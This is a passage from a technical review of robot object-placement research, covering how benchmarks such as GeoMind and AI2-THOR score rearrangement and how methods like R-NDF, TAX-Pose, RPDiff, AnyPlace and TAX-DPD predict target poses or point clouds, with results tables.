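GeoMind handles such cases better. Its scorer checks that a cube that belongs in a box is inside it, and requires an error under 1 cm for a cube that belongs on top of a block. Because the scorer waits one second, it also detects a cube that topples as soon as the robot lets go.

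However, it may not catch a robot that never lets go. Wang and colleagues ran two general-purpose robot control models, π0 and π0.5, with the gripper fixed in one position because the gripper outputs weren't reliable. They still got the best results of any learned model, 25.0% and 27.5%, on the tasks where the robot has to infer a location, such as a midpoint, and place a cube there. If the fingers stayed shut, the robots must have passed by holding the cube still near the target. A target pose describes where the object should be but doesn't specify whether the robot should still be holding it.

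### Side effects on other objects

Under Batra and colleagues' **"do no harm" test**, a robot that puts a mug exactly on target but knocks over a vase on the way scores zero for the whole task, because a useful robot has to understand what it is supposed to leave alone. Designers can exempt objects that nobody minds moving, or check the forces on objects instead of their poses.

Few benchmarks have adopted the rule against disturbing objects that are already in the right place. Of the five test tasks published with the proposal, only the AI2-THOR room task lists it. Weihs and colleagues kept the rule in a measure they call "fixed strict". It is the share of misplaced objects that the agent has put right, but it drops to zero if any object that was correct at the start is wrong at the end. An agent that restores four out of five objects scores 80%, but if it also moves a correctly placed lamp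 across the room, it scores 0%.

Their test is lenient because it uses the overlap rule. A box-shaped object can slide by a third of its length before the overlap falls below 50%, so a 30 cm laptop pushed 9 cm along the desk counts as undisturbed. A cup that the robot has knocked over also counts as undisturbed, as the table above shows, unless it broke. The simulator records breakage, and a broken object never counts as correct.

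Habitat 2.0 has only a partial substitute. The run fails if the total contact force on the robot's arm and body exceeds a limit meant to prevent damage to the robot and its surroundings. Each surface also holds five extra objects, whose final positions don't affect the result. A robot could gently sweep a glass off the table and still succeed, because pushing a glass takes little force.

In OCRTOC, the extra objects at the higher levels don't count towards the score. For objects that do have targets, a cap on each object's error limits the penalty for knocking one away. The 2020 cap grew with the object's size, so losing a spoon was penalised less than losing a kettle, and the organisers planned a constant cap for the 2021 competition. GeoMind's published success conditions cover only the object in question and, where relevant, the thing it should rest on or in. The Real Robot Challenge has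 just one cube, so there is nothing else to disturb.

Giving a zero for any disturbance treats one misplaced lamp the same as a wrecked room. Researchers who use the AI2-THOR task therefore also report the number of misplaced objects at the end divided by the number at the start. A robot that does nothing scores 1, and lower is better. MaSS, an earlier system, scored 1.015 on the test rooms. It put some objects back, with a fixed-strict score of 9.5%, but on average it left the rooms slightly messier than it found them. A benchmark that counted only the objects with targets would have given MaSS at least 9.5% without showing the added mess.

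### The scores

The Habitat 2.0 results date from 2021 and are weak evidence of what current systems could do. When picking up a single object, a learned controller succeeded 91.7% of the time in familiar settings. Its success rate fell to 86.3% with new furniture layouts, 74.7% with new objects and 52.7% with new kinds of furniture to pick from, such as shelves and armchairs. Szot and colleagues compared it with a classical system, which builds a point cloud of the scene from its depth cameras and searches for a collision-free arm movement. The classical system succeeded less often in familiar settings (70.2%) but more often with the new kinds of furniture (60.3%).

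Combining such skills into whole tasks was much harder. A single controller trained for everything failed almost completely. Separate skills run in a planned sequence did better, but one skill often ended in a state where the next couldn't succeed. For example, the robot parked where its arm couldn't reach, or opened a drawer only halfway. The geometric goal was part of the difficulty, because a bowl's coordinates give its location but not where the robot should stand to reach it, and there may be many suitable places or very few.

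Two more recent papers report results on room rearrangement in AI2-THOR. *Trial-Oriented Visual Rearrangement* (Liu, Song and colleagues, ICCV 2025) presents a system called TOR, and *Rethinking Visual Rearrangement from A Diffusion Perspective* (Qi, Song and colleagues, CVPR 2026) presents one called Diffusion Rearrangement. Success in the table below means that every object in the room ended up in its goal state.

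| System | Success | Fixed strict |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2021, goal shown side by side | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Best of 2021, goal from memory | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| TOR (2025), goal from memory | 18.5% | 40.6% |
| Diffusion Rearrangement (2026), goal from memory | 17.8% | 38.8% |
| Hand-written program that knows all poses (2021) | 83.4% | 91.2% |

Both newer systems build one point cloud of the room during the first visit and another during the second, then look for differences. In effect, they make their own target point cloud. TOR groups the differing points into objects, tries an action on one of them, and checks whether the number of differing points has decreased. If it hasn't, TOR tries the next most promising action. Without these retries, success fell from 18.5% to 11.3%. Most of the remaining failures came from changes that TOR never detected.

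Diffusion Rearrangement instead represents each changed object as a fuzzy blob with a centre and a spread, and a neural network moves the blobs step by step towards the goal arrangement. Qi and colleagues chose blobs because the overlap rule accepts a range of positions, so the robot doesn't need an exact estimate. When they added random errors of about 1 cm to the depth readings, success fell only from 17.8% to 17.5%.

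These scores don't show that TOR is better than Diffusion Rearrangement, because the two papers report different scores for the same older systems, despite having the same four authors. CAVR, a predecessor from the same group, has a success rate of 8.9% in the 2025 paper and 14.2% in the 2026 paper, while TIDEE has 1.0% and 11.7%. Both papers say they use the latest version of the challenge. Liu, Song and colleagues mention that the 2022 version had a bug in the open and close actions that systems could exploit, so the higher figures may come from that version, but neither paper explains the discrepancy. The 2026 paper also leaves TOR out of its comparison. The two papers do support the conclusion that success at rearranging single rooms from memory has risen from almost nothing to about 18% in five years. In homes with several rooms, TOR's success rate was 11.3% and Diffusion Rearrangement's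 was 8.4%, on different sets of tasks.

The hand-written program in the last row reads the current and goal poses directly from the simulator, and it restores more than four rooms in five. So most of the difficulty in this benchmark is finding out what has changed and where it belongs. A robot that had the target poses and could locate the objects would mostly just need to move around and issue commands.

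GeoMind shows an even larger gap. On the 20 basic task variants, a scripted controller that receives the correct target succeeded 99.3% of the time, while the best learned model, InternVLA-M1, reached 26.4%. Systems that use a general vision-language model to find the target and a script to move the arm scored between 4.0% and 16.9%. However, they used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were well behind the best models available by November 2026. None of the learned models was trained on GeoMind's tasks, which probably lowered their scores too.

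Wang and colleagues also tested how much of the failure comes from not knowing the target. When they gave π0.5 the target object's name and a visual cue, its success rate rose from 11.3% to 39.2% on the same tasks with the same scoring. Better information alone produced a large improvement, but the model still failed about three times in five.

In AI2-THOR and GeoMind, programs that were given geometric goals did several times better than those that had to infer them, which is a good argument for using such goals. But in AI2-THOR the simulator does all the grasping and most of the placing, and in GeoMind's placement tasks the robot starts with the object in its gripper. So neither result shows how often a robot with a perfect target pose would succeed if it also had to pick the object up.

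## How can a robot learn target poses from examples?

Writing a robot's target poses by hand is tedious. If a robot hangs one mug on a peg and reuses the same pose for a mug whose handle is 2 cm higher, the second mug will miss the peg. It is easier to show the robot a few examples of mugs hanging on racks, which researchers call demonstrations, and let a program work out the pose for the next mug.

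The program receives a point cloud of the object to be moved and another of the scene it should go into. It must output a rigid transform T that moves the object from its current pose to a correct placement. The object and scene may both have new shapes and start in any position. If the gripper grasps the object at pose G, moving the gripper to TG puts the object at its target, so separate software can handle the grasp and the arm's movement. Separate software must also first split the camera's point cloud into object and scene.

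The simplest approach is to train a neural network to output T directly, but this takes far more than a handful of demonstrations. In *SE(3)-Equivariant Relational Rearrangement with Neural Descriptor Fields*, Simeonov, Du and colleagues (2022) trained such a network on ten demonstrations of mug hanging. With new mugs and racks, it found a correct pose in 13% of trials. Their own method, Relational Neural Descriptor Fields (R-NDF), reached 84% with the same demonstrations.

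### Matching the parts that meet

R-NDF builds on *Neural Descriptor Fields* (2021), which introduced a way to recognise the same part on differently shaped objects. A network first learns to reconstruct shapes by predicting, from a mug's point cloud and a 3D position, whether that position is inside the mug. To predict this correctly, it must internally represent where the position lies relative to the handle, the rim and the base. The method uses the internal values from the network's layers as a descriptor, a list of numbers that characterises the position. Positions near the handles of two different mugs get similar descriptors, although nobody has labelled the handles.

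The network's design also guarantees that

f(x | P) = f(Tx | TP)

where f is the descriptor, x the position, P the mug's cloud and T any rigid transform. If the mug and the position move together, the descriptor stays the same. A position just inside the handle therefore has the same descriptor whether the mug is upright or lying on its side.

A single point can't determine an orientation, so the method uses a rigid cluster of at least three points and joins their descriptors into one list. To find the matching pose on a new mug, the program moves and rotates the cluster until its descriptors are as close as possible to the recorded ones.

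The original method assumed that the rack's shape and position were known. Simeonov and colleagues removed this assumption by using one descriptor network for mugs and another for racks. Hanging a mug then works as follows:

1. A person guides the robot through five to ten demonstrations with different mugs and racks. In one of them, the person also marks a single point near where the handle meets the peg.
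2. The program places the cluster at that point and records two sets of descriptors, one relative to the rack and one relative to the mug.
3. Given a new rack, the program moves the cluster until the rack descriptors match. The cluster is now at the new peg.
4. The program searches for the mug pose that makes the mug descriptors match at that same spot. This brings the new mug's handle to the new peg.

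A single demonstration doesn't show which features matter. For example, the peg's height above the table might be essential or accidental. R-NDF averages the descriptors from several demonstrations, so features they don't share count for less. It first has to place the cluster the same way on each pair of objects, or it would average descriptors of different parts. With upright mugs, one demonstration gave a success rate of 39.3%. Averaging raised this to 66.0%, and aligning the clusters before averaging raised it to 78.0%.

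A correction stage produced the last improvement, to 84.0%. The program locates the peg and the handle separately, and small errors in the two locations can add up to a miss. Another network therefore processes both objects together and adjusts the mug's pose. Simeonov and colleagues trained it by moving objects slightly out of their demonstrated arrangement and having it reverse the movement, an idea that later became a method of its own.

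R-NDF also succeeded in 74% of trials at putting a bowl on a mug and 80% at putting a bottle in a container. When the object to be moved started in any orientation instead of upright, the three rates fell only to between 70% and 75%, so the guarantee about rotation seems to hold in practice. These rates measure only the predicted pose, because the simulator put the object there directly and then checked that the two objects touched, had the right relative orientation and didn't overlap.

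The method needs only a few demonstrations, but it also needs a separate descriptor network for each category of object, trained on a collection of 3D models. Such models are easy to find for mugs but harder to find for an unusual kitchen gadget. The method also needs nearly complete point clouds, which took four depth cameras around the table to capture.

### Predicting where each point should go

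TAX-Pose, by Pan and colleagues, uses one system to process the point clouds of both objects and predict the transform between them. It was designed this way to avoid the errors that accumulate when the two objects are located separately. It needs neither the marked point nor the collection of 3D models.

Suppose a mug was hanging correctly on a rack, and then someone moved the mug by a transform T_α and the rack by T_β. The transform that puts the mug back on the rack is

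T_αβ = T_β T_α⁻¹

which undoes the mug's movement and then applies the rack's. Pan and colleagues call this the cross-pose. The formula also provides training data. A program can take the cloud of one hanging mug, move the mug and the rack at random as often as it likes, and calculate the right answer each time.

The network predicts where each point on the mug should end up, rather than outputting the cross-pose directly. For each mug point, it first takes a weighted average of the rack's points, called a soft correspondence. A point on the inside of the handle might get half its weight from a peg point at a height of 20 cm and half from one at 22 cm, which puts it at 21 cm. An average of rack points always lies inside the rack's outer envelope (its convex hull), but most of a hanging mug is outside it, so the network then adds a correction vector to each point, which can move it anywhere.

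The predicted points usually don't form a perfect copy of the mug, so the program finds the rigid transform that best fits them. This is the same calculation that recovers a pose from known matches, except that each point has a learned weight. The full version also matches the rack's points to the mug. After training, the largest weights are around the handle and the peg, so a poor prediction for the mug's far side has little effect on the transform.

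In simulation, with ten demonstrations, TAX-Pose placed 97% of unfamiliar mugs stably on the rack when they started upright. It also predicted the gripper's pose for picking up the mug, and the whole sequence succeeded in 96% of trials. This fell to 63% when mugs started in arbitrary orientations. The original Neural Descriptor Fields method succeeded in 88% of trials with upright mugs and 58% with arbitrary orientations. With a single demonstration and upright mugs, the gap was larger, at 77% for TAX-Pose and 46% for Neural Descriptor Fields. Pan and colleagues didn't compare TAX-Pose with R-NDF in these tests, and the two papers' figures don't show which is better because they come from different procedures.

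A real robot did considerably worse. Pan and colleagues demonstrated hanging each of ten real mugs once. The peg then ended up through the handle in 62% of 50 trials with those mugs in new poses and 54% of 50 trials with ten unseen mugs. They note that TAX-Pose gets worse when part of an object is missing from the point cloud, which may account for some of the drop.

### Two free slots and one answer

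R-NDF's tests and TAX-Pose's mug tests used one rack at a time, and TAX-Pose assumes there is one correct pose. But a half-full bookshelf can have more than one. Suppose the shelf is 80 cm wide and has two free slots, at 20 cm and 60 cm from the left end. Half the demonstrations put the new book in the left slot and half in the right.

A network that gives one answer has to choose one position for the book. If its training minimises the average squared error, the scores are:

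- at 20 cm, the error is 0 for half the demonstrations and 40 cm for the rest, so the average squared error is 800;
- at 40 cm, the error is always 20 cm, so the average squared error is 400.

The training therefore leads to a prediction of 40 cm, which is in the middle of the other books. Using plain distance instead of squared distance doesn't solve this, because every position from 20 to 60 cm then has the same average error of 20 cm. More demonstrations don't help either, since they only make the average more precise.

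Robots do make this mistake in tests. *Learning Distributional Demonstration Spaces for Task-Specific Cross-Pose Estimation* retrained TAX-Pose for scenes with two racks, where a mug could hang on either. TAX-Pose's placement success fell from 84% with one rack to 7% with two, and it tended to put mugs between the racks.

Adding a random input to the network can make its answers more varied, since different random values can lead to different slots. Simeonov, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Shelving, Stacking, Hanging* with a network that predicts the placement in one step. Success on a bookshelf task rose from 2% to only 17%. The book's predicted pose changed smoothly with the random input, and many values still put the book between two slots.

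### Undoing small displacements

Simeonov and colleagues' own method, Relational Pose Diffusion (RPDiff), avoids the averaging by breaking the prediction into small moves. It is a diffusion model, a type of model best known for generating images, and it learns to remove noise a little at a time. In RPDiff, the noise is a displacement of the object.

Training starts from a book correctly placed on a shelf. A program picks a large random displacement, with any rotation and any position within the box that encloses the scene, and divides it into five equal steps. It moves the book along the first t of these steps, where t is a random number from 1 to 5. The network receives the displaced book, the scene and t, and learns to undo only the last step taken.

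The shelf example shows why this helps. Consider only the book's position along the shelf, with random displacements that can end anywhere from 0 to 80 cm:

| Steps taken | Book from the 20 cm slot | Book from the 60 cm slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 16 to 32 cm | 48 to 64 cm |
| 2 of 5 | 12 to 44 cm | 36 to 68 cm |
| 5 of 5 | 0 to 80 cm | 0 to 80 cm |

After one step, the ranges don't overlap, so a book at 25 cm can only have come from the left slot and there is only one right answer. After five steps, a book at 40 cm could have come from either slot. Undoing the last step would mean moving it 4 cm left or 4 cm right, and the average of those two moves is no movement. Simeonov and colleagues found that when they made the network use only its settings for large displacements, the object drifted towards an averaged position or hardly moved.

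To place a new book, the program makes many copies of the book's point cloud and puts each at a random pose in the scene. It then applies 50 small moves to each copy. Most moves use the settings for small displacements, which move a book into a nearby slot, and a few use the settings for large displacements, which bring in books from further away. The program also jiggles each copy at random to free any that are stuck, gradually reducing the jiggling and stopping it for the last ten moves. In the example, a copy that starts near 25 cm would normally settle in the left slot and one that starts near 65 cm in the right, so the random starts produce different target poses.

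Some copies still end up where there is no slot, so a second network, the classifier, scores each result from 0 to 1. Its training examples are correct placements, labelled 1, and randomly displaced ones, labelled 0. The robot can use the highest-scoring pose that its arm can reach. Averaged over the tasks, choosing the highest score gave a success rate of 88%, against 83% for choosing a result at random. So most of the copies had already ended in a good place, and the classifier mainly removed those that hadn't.

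With only two steps, each step was so large that the network averaged again, while with 50 it learned such small movements that the object often never reached its target. Training the network to undo the whole displacement at once, instead of one step at a time, reduced average success from 88% to 76%.

Cropping the scene made a bigger difference. Before each move, RPDiff discards every scene point outside a box around the book's current position. The box starts large, when the book may be far from any slot, and shrinks over later moves. A slot at one end of a shelf then looks much like a slot at the other end, and the network doesn't have to learn each combination of books elsewhere.

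| Part of the scene used | Mug on rack | Book on shelf | Can in cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 58% | 62% | 42% |
| Box of fixed size | 76% | 92% | 75% |
| Shrinking box | 86% | 94% | 85% |

### How good are RPDiff's results?

Simeonov and colleagues tested RPDiff on five tasks, running 100 trials of each with shapes it hadn't seen. They compared it with R-NDF, with the one-step network and with a grid method. The grid method divides the scene into small cubes, scores each one as a place for the object, zooms in on the best one, then picks a rotation from a fixed list.

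| Task | RPDiff | Grid method | R-NDF | One-step network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, one rack with one hook | 92% | 31% | 75% | 83% |
| Mug, one rack with two hooks | 83% | 31% | 29% | 17% |
| Mug, several racks | 86% | 26% | 0% | 1% |
| Book on a partly filled shelf | 94% | 57% | 0% | 2% |
| Can in a partly filled cabinet | 85% | 51% | 14% | 8% |

R-NDF and the one-step network do fairly well with one rack and one hook, but very poorly when a second hook is added. The grid method handles multiple options better because it can give high scores to several cubes at once, but its rotations are often slightly off, enough to stop a book from going in.

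R-NDF fails for a different reason from the one-step network. It compresses the whole scene into a single code, which can describe one rack but not a shelf full of books, and a poor code produces poor descriptors. The version in this comparison lacked the correction stage, but that stage had added only 3 to 6 percentage points on the original mug task, so its absence can't explain a score of zero.

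The comparison is less informative about learning from a few examples. RPDiff trained on 950 to 3,240 demonstrations per task. Scripts generated them in a simulator where the position of every slot was known. Simeonov and colleagues acknowledge that this many demonstrations would be hard to collect by hand. TAX-Pose is still the more relevant method for someone who wants to teach a robot one new task by showing it ten times.

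The success rates are also weak evidence of how well a robot would perform, because the simulator contained no robot. It moved the object directly, in a straight line from an approach pose that the researchers derived from their knowledge of each task. If the object hit something too early, the simulator moved it back, shifted and turned it slightly, and tried again, up to ten times. These retries imitate a robot that can adjust by touch, so a predicted pose could be slightly wrong and still succeed.

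Even with this help, some trials failed. RPDiff sometimes put a book where there was already another, or a can where it would knock over a stack. Mugs with little room between the handle and the peg were also difficult. The team also used RPDiff on a real arm to shelve books, stack cans and hang mugs, but noticed that its predictions were worse than in simulation. The arm carried out each placement without checking it along the way.

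### How many placements does it find?

Having several valid placements is useful because the robot may be unable to carry out some of them. In the real-world demonstrations, some geometrically valid poses were out of the arm's reach or would have caused a collision. Simeonov and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the available placements RPDiff found to within 3.5 cm and 5 degrees. With 32 random starts, it found slightly more than half of them on average.

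Finding more placements makes RPDiff somewhat less reliable. On the bookshelf, it succeeded in every trial but found only 37% of the placements when it divided its moves equally among the five displacement settings. When it relied much more on the settings for small displacements, it found 52%, but success fell to 90% because more of the copies moved to whatever was nearby, including spots without a slot.

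### Choosing the place first

Another way to avoid averaging is to choose a location first and then predict the pose. TAX-PoseD, the distributional version of TAX-Pose from *Learning Distributional Demonstration Spaces for Task-Specific Cross-Pose Estimation*, first selects one point on the mug and one in the scene. It then gives the TAX-Pose network the distance from every other point to the selected one. If the selected scene point is on the left rack, the network only has to predict a pose that hangs the mug there.

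During training, one network takes the finished arrangement as input and selects the points, which determines the rack before TAX-Pose makes its prediction. A second network takes only the starting scene and is trained to reproduce the first network's selections. Since the starting scene doesn't show which rack the demonstrator used, the second network spreads its probability over all of them. At test time, the program draws a point from this distribution, and drawing again can lead to another rack.

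With two racks, TAX-PoseD placed objects successfully 57% of the time, compared with 7% for TAX-Pose. With three racks, the rates were 59% and 14%, although TAX-PoseD had trained only on scenes with two. With one rack, the two versions were about equal (82% and 84%). TAX-PoseD kept TAX-Pose's main advantage of needing only ten demonstrations. The researchers made the two-rack scenes by copying the rack in each demonstration's point cloud and pasting it elsewhere.

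Selecting an actual point seems important. When the researchers used a conventional random code instead, success with two racks was at most 41%. If one range of codes means the left rack and another means the right, the codes in between have no sensible meaning, whereas every point on a rack belongs to one rack or the other. The second network matters too. Training with an even spread over all the scene's points instead worked just as well with two racks (60%), but success dropped to 18% with three.

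*AnyPlace* (Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, to choose locations. Asked, for example, to point to the hole where a vial can go, the model marks all the candidate locations in a camera image, and a program cuts out the part of the point cloud around each mark. A pose predictor with the same structure as RPDiff's then works only on that small region. The team trained the predictor on 5,370 simulated placements with 1,489 computer-generated objects and used it on real objects without further training.

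The pose predictors are so similar that a comparison with RPDiff mostly shows the effect of choosing the location first. Zhao and colleagues trained both methods on the same data, with a separate model for each task, and left out RPDiff's classifier. Unlike in RPDiff's own tests, a simulated robot had to pick up the object and place it.

| Task | RPDiff | AnyPlace |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 80.3% | 80.2% |
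| Hanging a cup | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| Peg in a single hole | 22.9% | 31.0% |
| Vial in one of many holes | 16.5% | 92.7% |

Nearly all the benefit is in the vial task, and the shelf example suggests why. If the shelf's two slots were less than 20 cm apart, the ranges in the first row of the table would overlap, and RPDiff would face some ambiguity even after the smallest displacement. A vial rack has many holes within a few centimetres of each other, but AnyPlace takes its random starting positions from the small region around one hole, so the other holes hardly matter.

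AnyPlace's success comes only partly from its vision-language model. Zhao and colleagues also combined that model with a pose predictor that scores thousands of random rotations instead of removing displacements step by step. This version inserted 65.6% of the vials. In ten trials on a real arm with a standard laboratory vial rack, RPDiff succeeded zero times, the scoring version five times and AnyPlace eight times. Ten trials are few, but the methods ranked in the same order in simulation. In the September 2025 version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues report an average success and coverage rate of 76% over three real-world tasks.

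Using a language model also helps identify which valid placement the user wants, which the other methods don't address. RPDiff's classifier only estimates whether a placement is valid, so its scores don't reflect whether the user wants the top shelf or the bottom one. With AnyPlace, the user can ask for a particular shelf, and in a demonstration the robot put a bottle in different places according to the description. However, the pose predictor doesn't receive the instruction, so the user can choose which hook a mug hangs on but not which way the mug faces.

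Precision remains a problem. AnyPlace failed more than two-thirds of the time at inserting a peg, even when there was only one hole. Zhao and colleagues say that the point clouds it receives limit its accuracy, and suggest using force sensors to guide the final few millimetres. *Disentangled Point Diffusion for Precise Object Placement* attributes much of the imprecision to predicting a pose, and predicts the target point cloud instead.

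## When is a target point cloud better than a target pose?

For one rigid object of known shape, a target pose is the better goal. It takes six numbers, while a cloud of 512 points takes 1,536 and adds nothing about where the object should go. A target cloud becomes useful when a program has to predict placements for shapes it hasn't seen. If the object can bend, a single pose can't describe the goal.

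### Where is a mug's origin?

A target pose for "any mug" needs a frame that all mugs share. Suppose a short mug has its handle 4 cm above the base and a tall one has it at 6 cm. If the origin is at the centre of the base, one target pose stands both mugs on a table, but no single pose hangs both on a peg. If the origin is at the middle of the handle, one pose hangs both, but the pose that stands the short mug on the table would put the tall mug's base 2 cm below the tabletop.

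Manuelli and colleagues rejected using a single target pose for a whole category because the pose is physically impossible for some objects and doesn't do the job for others. They instead use a few labelled points, such as the centre of the rim. This avoids the need for a coordinate frame shared across the category, but a person has to choose the points and write the conditions for each kind of task.

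A target cloud needs neither, because it gives the final position of each point on this particular mug, tall or short. However, a list of points doesn't keep the mug rigid. If a network predicts the points separately, the predicted mug may have a bent handle or a swollen rim, which the real ceramic mug can't match. TAX-Pose solved this by fitting a rigid transform to its predicted points, and later systems for rigid objects do the same.

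### Generating the finished arrangement

*IMAGINATION POLICY* (Huang, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2024) generates a target point cloud of both objects together. The program receives point clouds of, for example, a flower and a mug, plus an instruction in words. It starts with a random position for every point, and a network moves the points little by little until they form a flower standing in a mug. Each generated point corresponds to a point on one of the original objects, so the program can fit one rigid transform to the flower and another to the mug, and combine the two into a placement.

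Huang and colleagues argue that a program that outputs a pose directly loses information about how the surfaces should meet. They tested this on six simulated tasks from the RLBench collection, using ten demonstrations. Imagination Policy slid a knife into its slot in a knife block in 43% of trials and plugged in a charger in 27%. A version of RPDiff that they adapted to learn all six tasks at once succeeded in 3% and 0% of trials. The test was hard for RPDiff, whose developers had trained it on about a thousand or more demonstrations per task. Imagination Policy is also slow, taking 1,000 small steps and 20 seconds to generate a batch of clouds.

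Generating the cloud may not have been what helped. The system in *MATCH POLICY* (2024) finds placements by aligning existing clouds, without generating a new one. It did better than Imagination Policy on four of the same six tasks, including the knife and charger tasks.

*Rectified Point Flow* (2025) also moves points and recovers poses from them, but outside robot placement. It reports state-of-the-art results on six benchmarks for aligning scans and assembling objects from parts. The method can handle interchangeable parts. For example, any of a table's four identical legs can go in any corner, so a single "correct" pose for each leg would be arbitrary. However, some of the assemblies it generates look plausible but wouldn't work mechanically.

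### How TAX-DPD works

In April 2026, Lyuxing He, Eric Cai and colleagues presented a system called TAX-DPD in *Disentangled Point Diffusion for Precise Object Placement*. They wanted to fix a problem of scale. A diffusion model starts from noise of a fixed size, say 2 units across. If those 2 units represent a scene 1 m wide, a 1 mm error is only 0.002 units and the model has trouble correcting it. If they represent a 10 cm mug, the same error is ten times larger, but the noise no longer reaches the other racks in the scene. TAX-DPD therefore handles the two scales separately:

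1. For each point in the scene, a network suggests a location for the object's centre and gives the suggestion a weight. The program draws one suggestion at random, in proportion to the weights.
2. A diffusion model works out the details around that location. It splits the target cloud into its centre and its "shape", which is the cloud shifted so that its centre is at the origin. Both start as random noise, and the model removes the noise from both over 100 steps. At each step it receives the scene with its current guess in place.
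3. The program adds the shape, the centre and the rough location together to get the target cloud. If the object is rigid, it then fits a rigid transform to the cloud.

The network in step 1 produces a Gaussian mixture model, a probability distribution made of many overlapping bell curves. Training minimises

−log Σ wᵢ exp(−‖cᵢ − μ‖² / 2σ²)

where cᵢ is a suggested centre, wᵢ its weight, μ the centre in the demonstration and σ the width of each bell curve. Take the shelf from the previous section, with free slots at 20 cm and 60 cm, and let σ be 5 cm. If the network splits its weight equally between the slots, the sum is about 0.5 for every demonstration and the loss is 0.7. If it puts all the weight halfway, at 40 cm, it is 20 cm off every time and the loss is 8. So this training favours committing to real slots, whereas training on squared error favours the middle.

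For a rigid object such as a mug, "shape" in step 2 amounts to orientation, because a rigid cloud with its centre fixed can only turn. He and colleagues also add random rotations of the whole object, typically about 45 degrees, to the training noise, so that the model learns to undo rotations as well as scattered points.

The fit in step 3 has to tolerate stray points. The program picks three points at random, computes the transform that takes them from their current to their predicted positions, and counts how many other points the transform brings within a threshold distance of their predicted positions. It repeats this many times, keeps the transform with the highest count, and refits it to all the points that were within the threshold.

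Random noise in a target point cloud is less of a problem because the errors mostly cancel when the points are averaged. If each of 512 points is off by a random 5 mm along each axis, their average is off by only about 0.2 mm along each axis (5 divided by the square root of 512). Errors that the points share don't cancel, so if every point is 5 mm too far left, the mug will also end up 5 mm too far left.

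For a rigid object, then, TAX-DPD still ends with a target pose. The cloud is a way of predicting the pose.

### Do the points make the difference?

He and colleagues tested TAX-DPD on RPDiff's five placement tasks, with 100 trials each and the same simulated controller. They also trained TAX3D, an earlier point-based system by some of the same researchers, and several altered versions of their own system.

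| System | Mug, several racks | Book on shelf | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAX3D | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| TAX-DPD, shape and centre not separated | 61% | 53% | 72% |
| RPDiff | 86% | 94% | 88% |
| TAX-DPD, predicting a pose | 89% | 96% | 93% |
| TAX-DPD | 95% | 99% | 97% |

A version of TAX-DPD that predicts a pose but keeps the rest of the design beats RPDiff by five points, so the switch from poses to point clouds accounts for about four points of TAX-DPD's nine-point lead. The top two rows also show that a badly organised point-cloud method can do much worse than a good pose method.

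The versions in the last two rows differ only in how they represent the object's orientation. One uses hundreds of moved points, and the other uses a rotation written with six numbers. Both choose a rough location and predict the object's centre in the same way, so the comparison is narrower than "points against poses" suggests.

To find out where the points help, He and colleagues simplified the task with several racks by using a single mug and a fixed set of racks. The two versions then did almost equally well, succeeding in 98% of trials with points and 97% with poses. With varied, unfamiliar mugs and racks, the rates were 95% and 89%. This fits the argument about frames, because with only one mug any frame is as good as another. A gap of six successes in 100 trials could be partly due to chance, but the pose version did worse on all five tasks, with 35 failures in 500 trials compared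 with 14 for the point version.

### Plugging in connectors

A mug can hang on a peg even if it is a few millimetres out of place, but a plug that far off won't go into its socket. He and colleagues used three connectors from a standard test board for robot assembly. They recorded 20 successful insertions for each connector, 16 for training and four for checking the training. One camera captured the underside of the plug in the gripper and another the socket. The robot held the plug differently each time, shifted by up to 5 mm and turned by up to 10 degrees, so it couldn't repeat a stored movement.

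Errors this small are difficult to measure, so the robot began each test by gripping a plug already in its socket and pulling it out, according to the project page for *Object-Centric Point Diffusion for 3D Goal Prediction*. The gripper's position while the plug was still in the socket gave the correct answer, which the prediction program didn't receive.

| Connector | TAX-Pose | TAX-DPD | Average error of TAX-DPD |
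|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.72 mm, 1.18° |
| DSUB-25 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 1.00 mm, 1.36° |
| SSD | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 2.75 mm, 2.77° |
| Waterproof, two valid placements | not tested | 18 of 20 | not measured |

On the DSUB-25, a wide plug with 25 contacts, TAX-DPD's average error was 0.53 mm when the plug went in and 1.96 mm when it didn't.

The SSD connector is tall, which magnifies rotation errors. The cameras see the bottom of the plug, but the robot has to position the gripper higher up. If the gripper holds a plug 10 cm above its bottom face, a 2-degree error in the face's angle moves the gripper by 3.5 mm. TAX-Pose was off by an average of 14 degrees and 16 mm and failed every time.

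These results are impressive for so few demonstrations, but they don't show that clouds beat poses on real hardware, because TAX-Pose also predicts points, though in a single step. The team also made the task easier for both systems by tuning the positions from which the cameras viewed each part and drawing boxes by hand to cut the plug and socket out of the clouds. The project page shows the robot inserting connectors that a person has just handed to it, which is closer to ordinary use, but gives no success rate.

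### Objects that bend

A rigid transform keeps the distance between any two points the same. When someone folds a 60 cm towel in half, two ends that were 60 cm apart touch, so no rigid transform can describe the result. *Non-rigid Relative Placement through 3D Dense Diffusion* (Cai, Donca and colleagues, 2024) presents TAX3D, which instead gives every point its own displacement. One end of the towel might move 60 cm while the other stays put. TAX3D starts with random displacements and uses a diffusion model to refine them until the points form, for example, a cloth on a hanger.

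In simulation, a robot had to hang a cloth by a hole in it. After training on 64 demonstrations, TAX3D's two versions succeeded with 90% and 95% of unfamiliar cloths. When the hanger was outside the range of positions used in training, they succeeded 85% and 80% of the time. 3D Diffusion Policy, which turns point clouds directly into robot movements, succeeded with 38% of unfamiliar cloths and 3% of the time with the hanger outside the training range. Some of the difference comes from TAX3D describing the cloth and the hanger each relative to its own centre. Without this, TAX3D never succeeded with the hanger outside the training range.

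The averaging problem returns with cloths that have two holes, because the cloth can be hung by either one. Versions of the network that gave one direct answer hung 60% and 65% of these cloths, and the diffusion versions hung 98% and 85%. He and colleagues later made the task harder by adding a second hanger. TAX-DPD succeeded in 78% of trials and TAX3D in 50%, with the same learned controller moving the cloth. The only change TAX-DPD needs for cloth is to leave out the rigid fit.

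Training both systems requires knowing where each point of the cloth ended up. A simulator provides this automatically. For ten demonstrations with a real cloth, Cai and colleagues used software that tracks points through a video. They showed the robot hanging cloth on pegs but did not measure a success rate. Real cloth is so hard to track that He and colleagues left it for future work.

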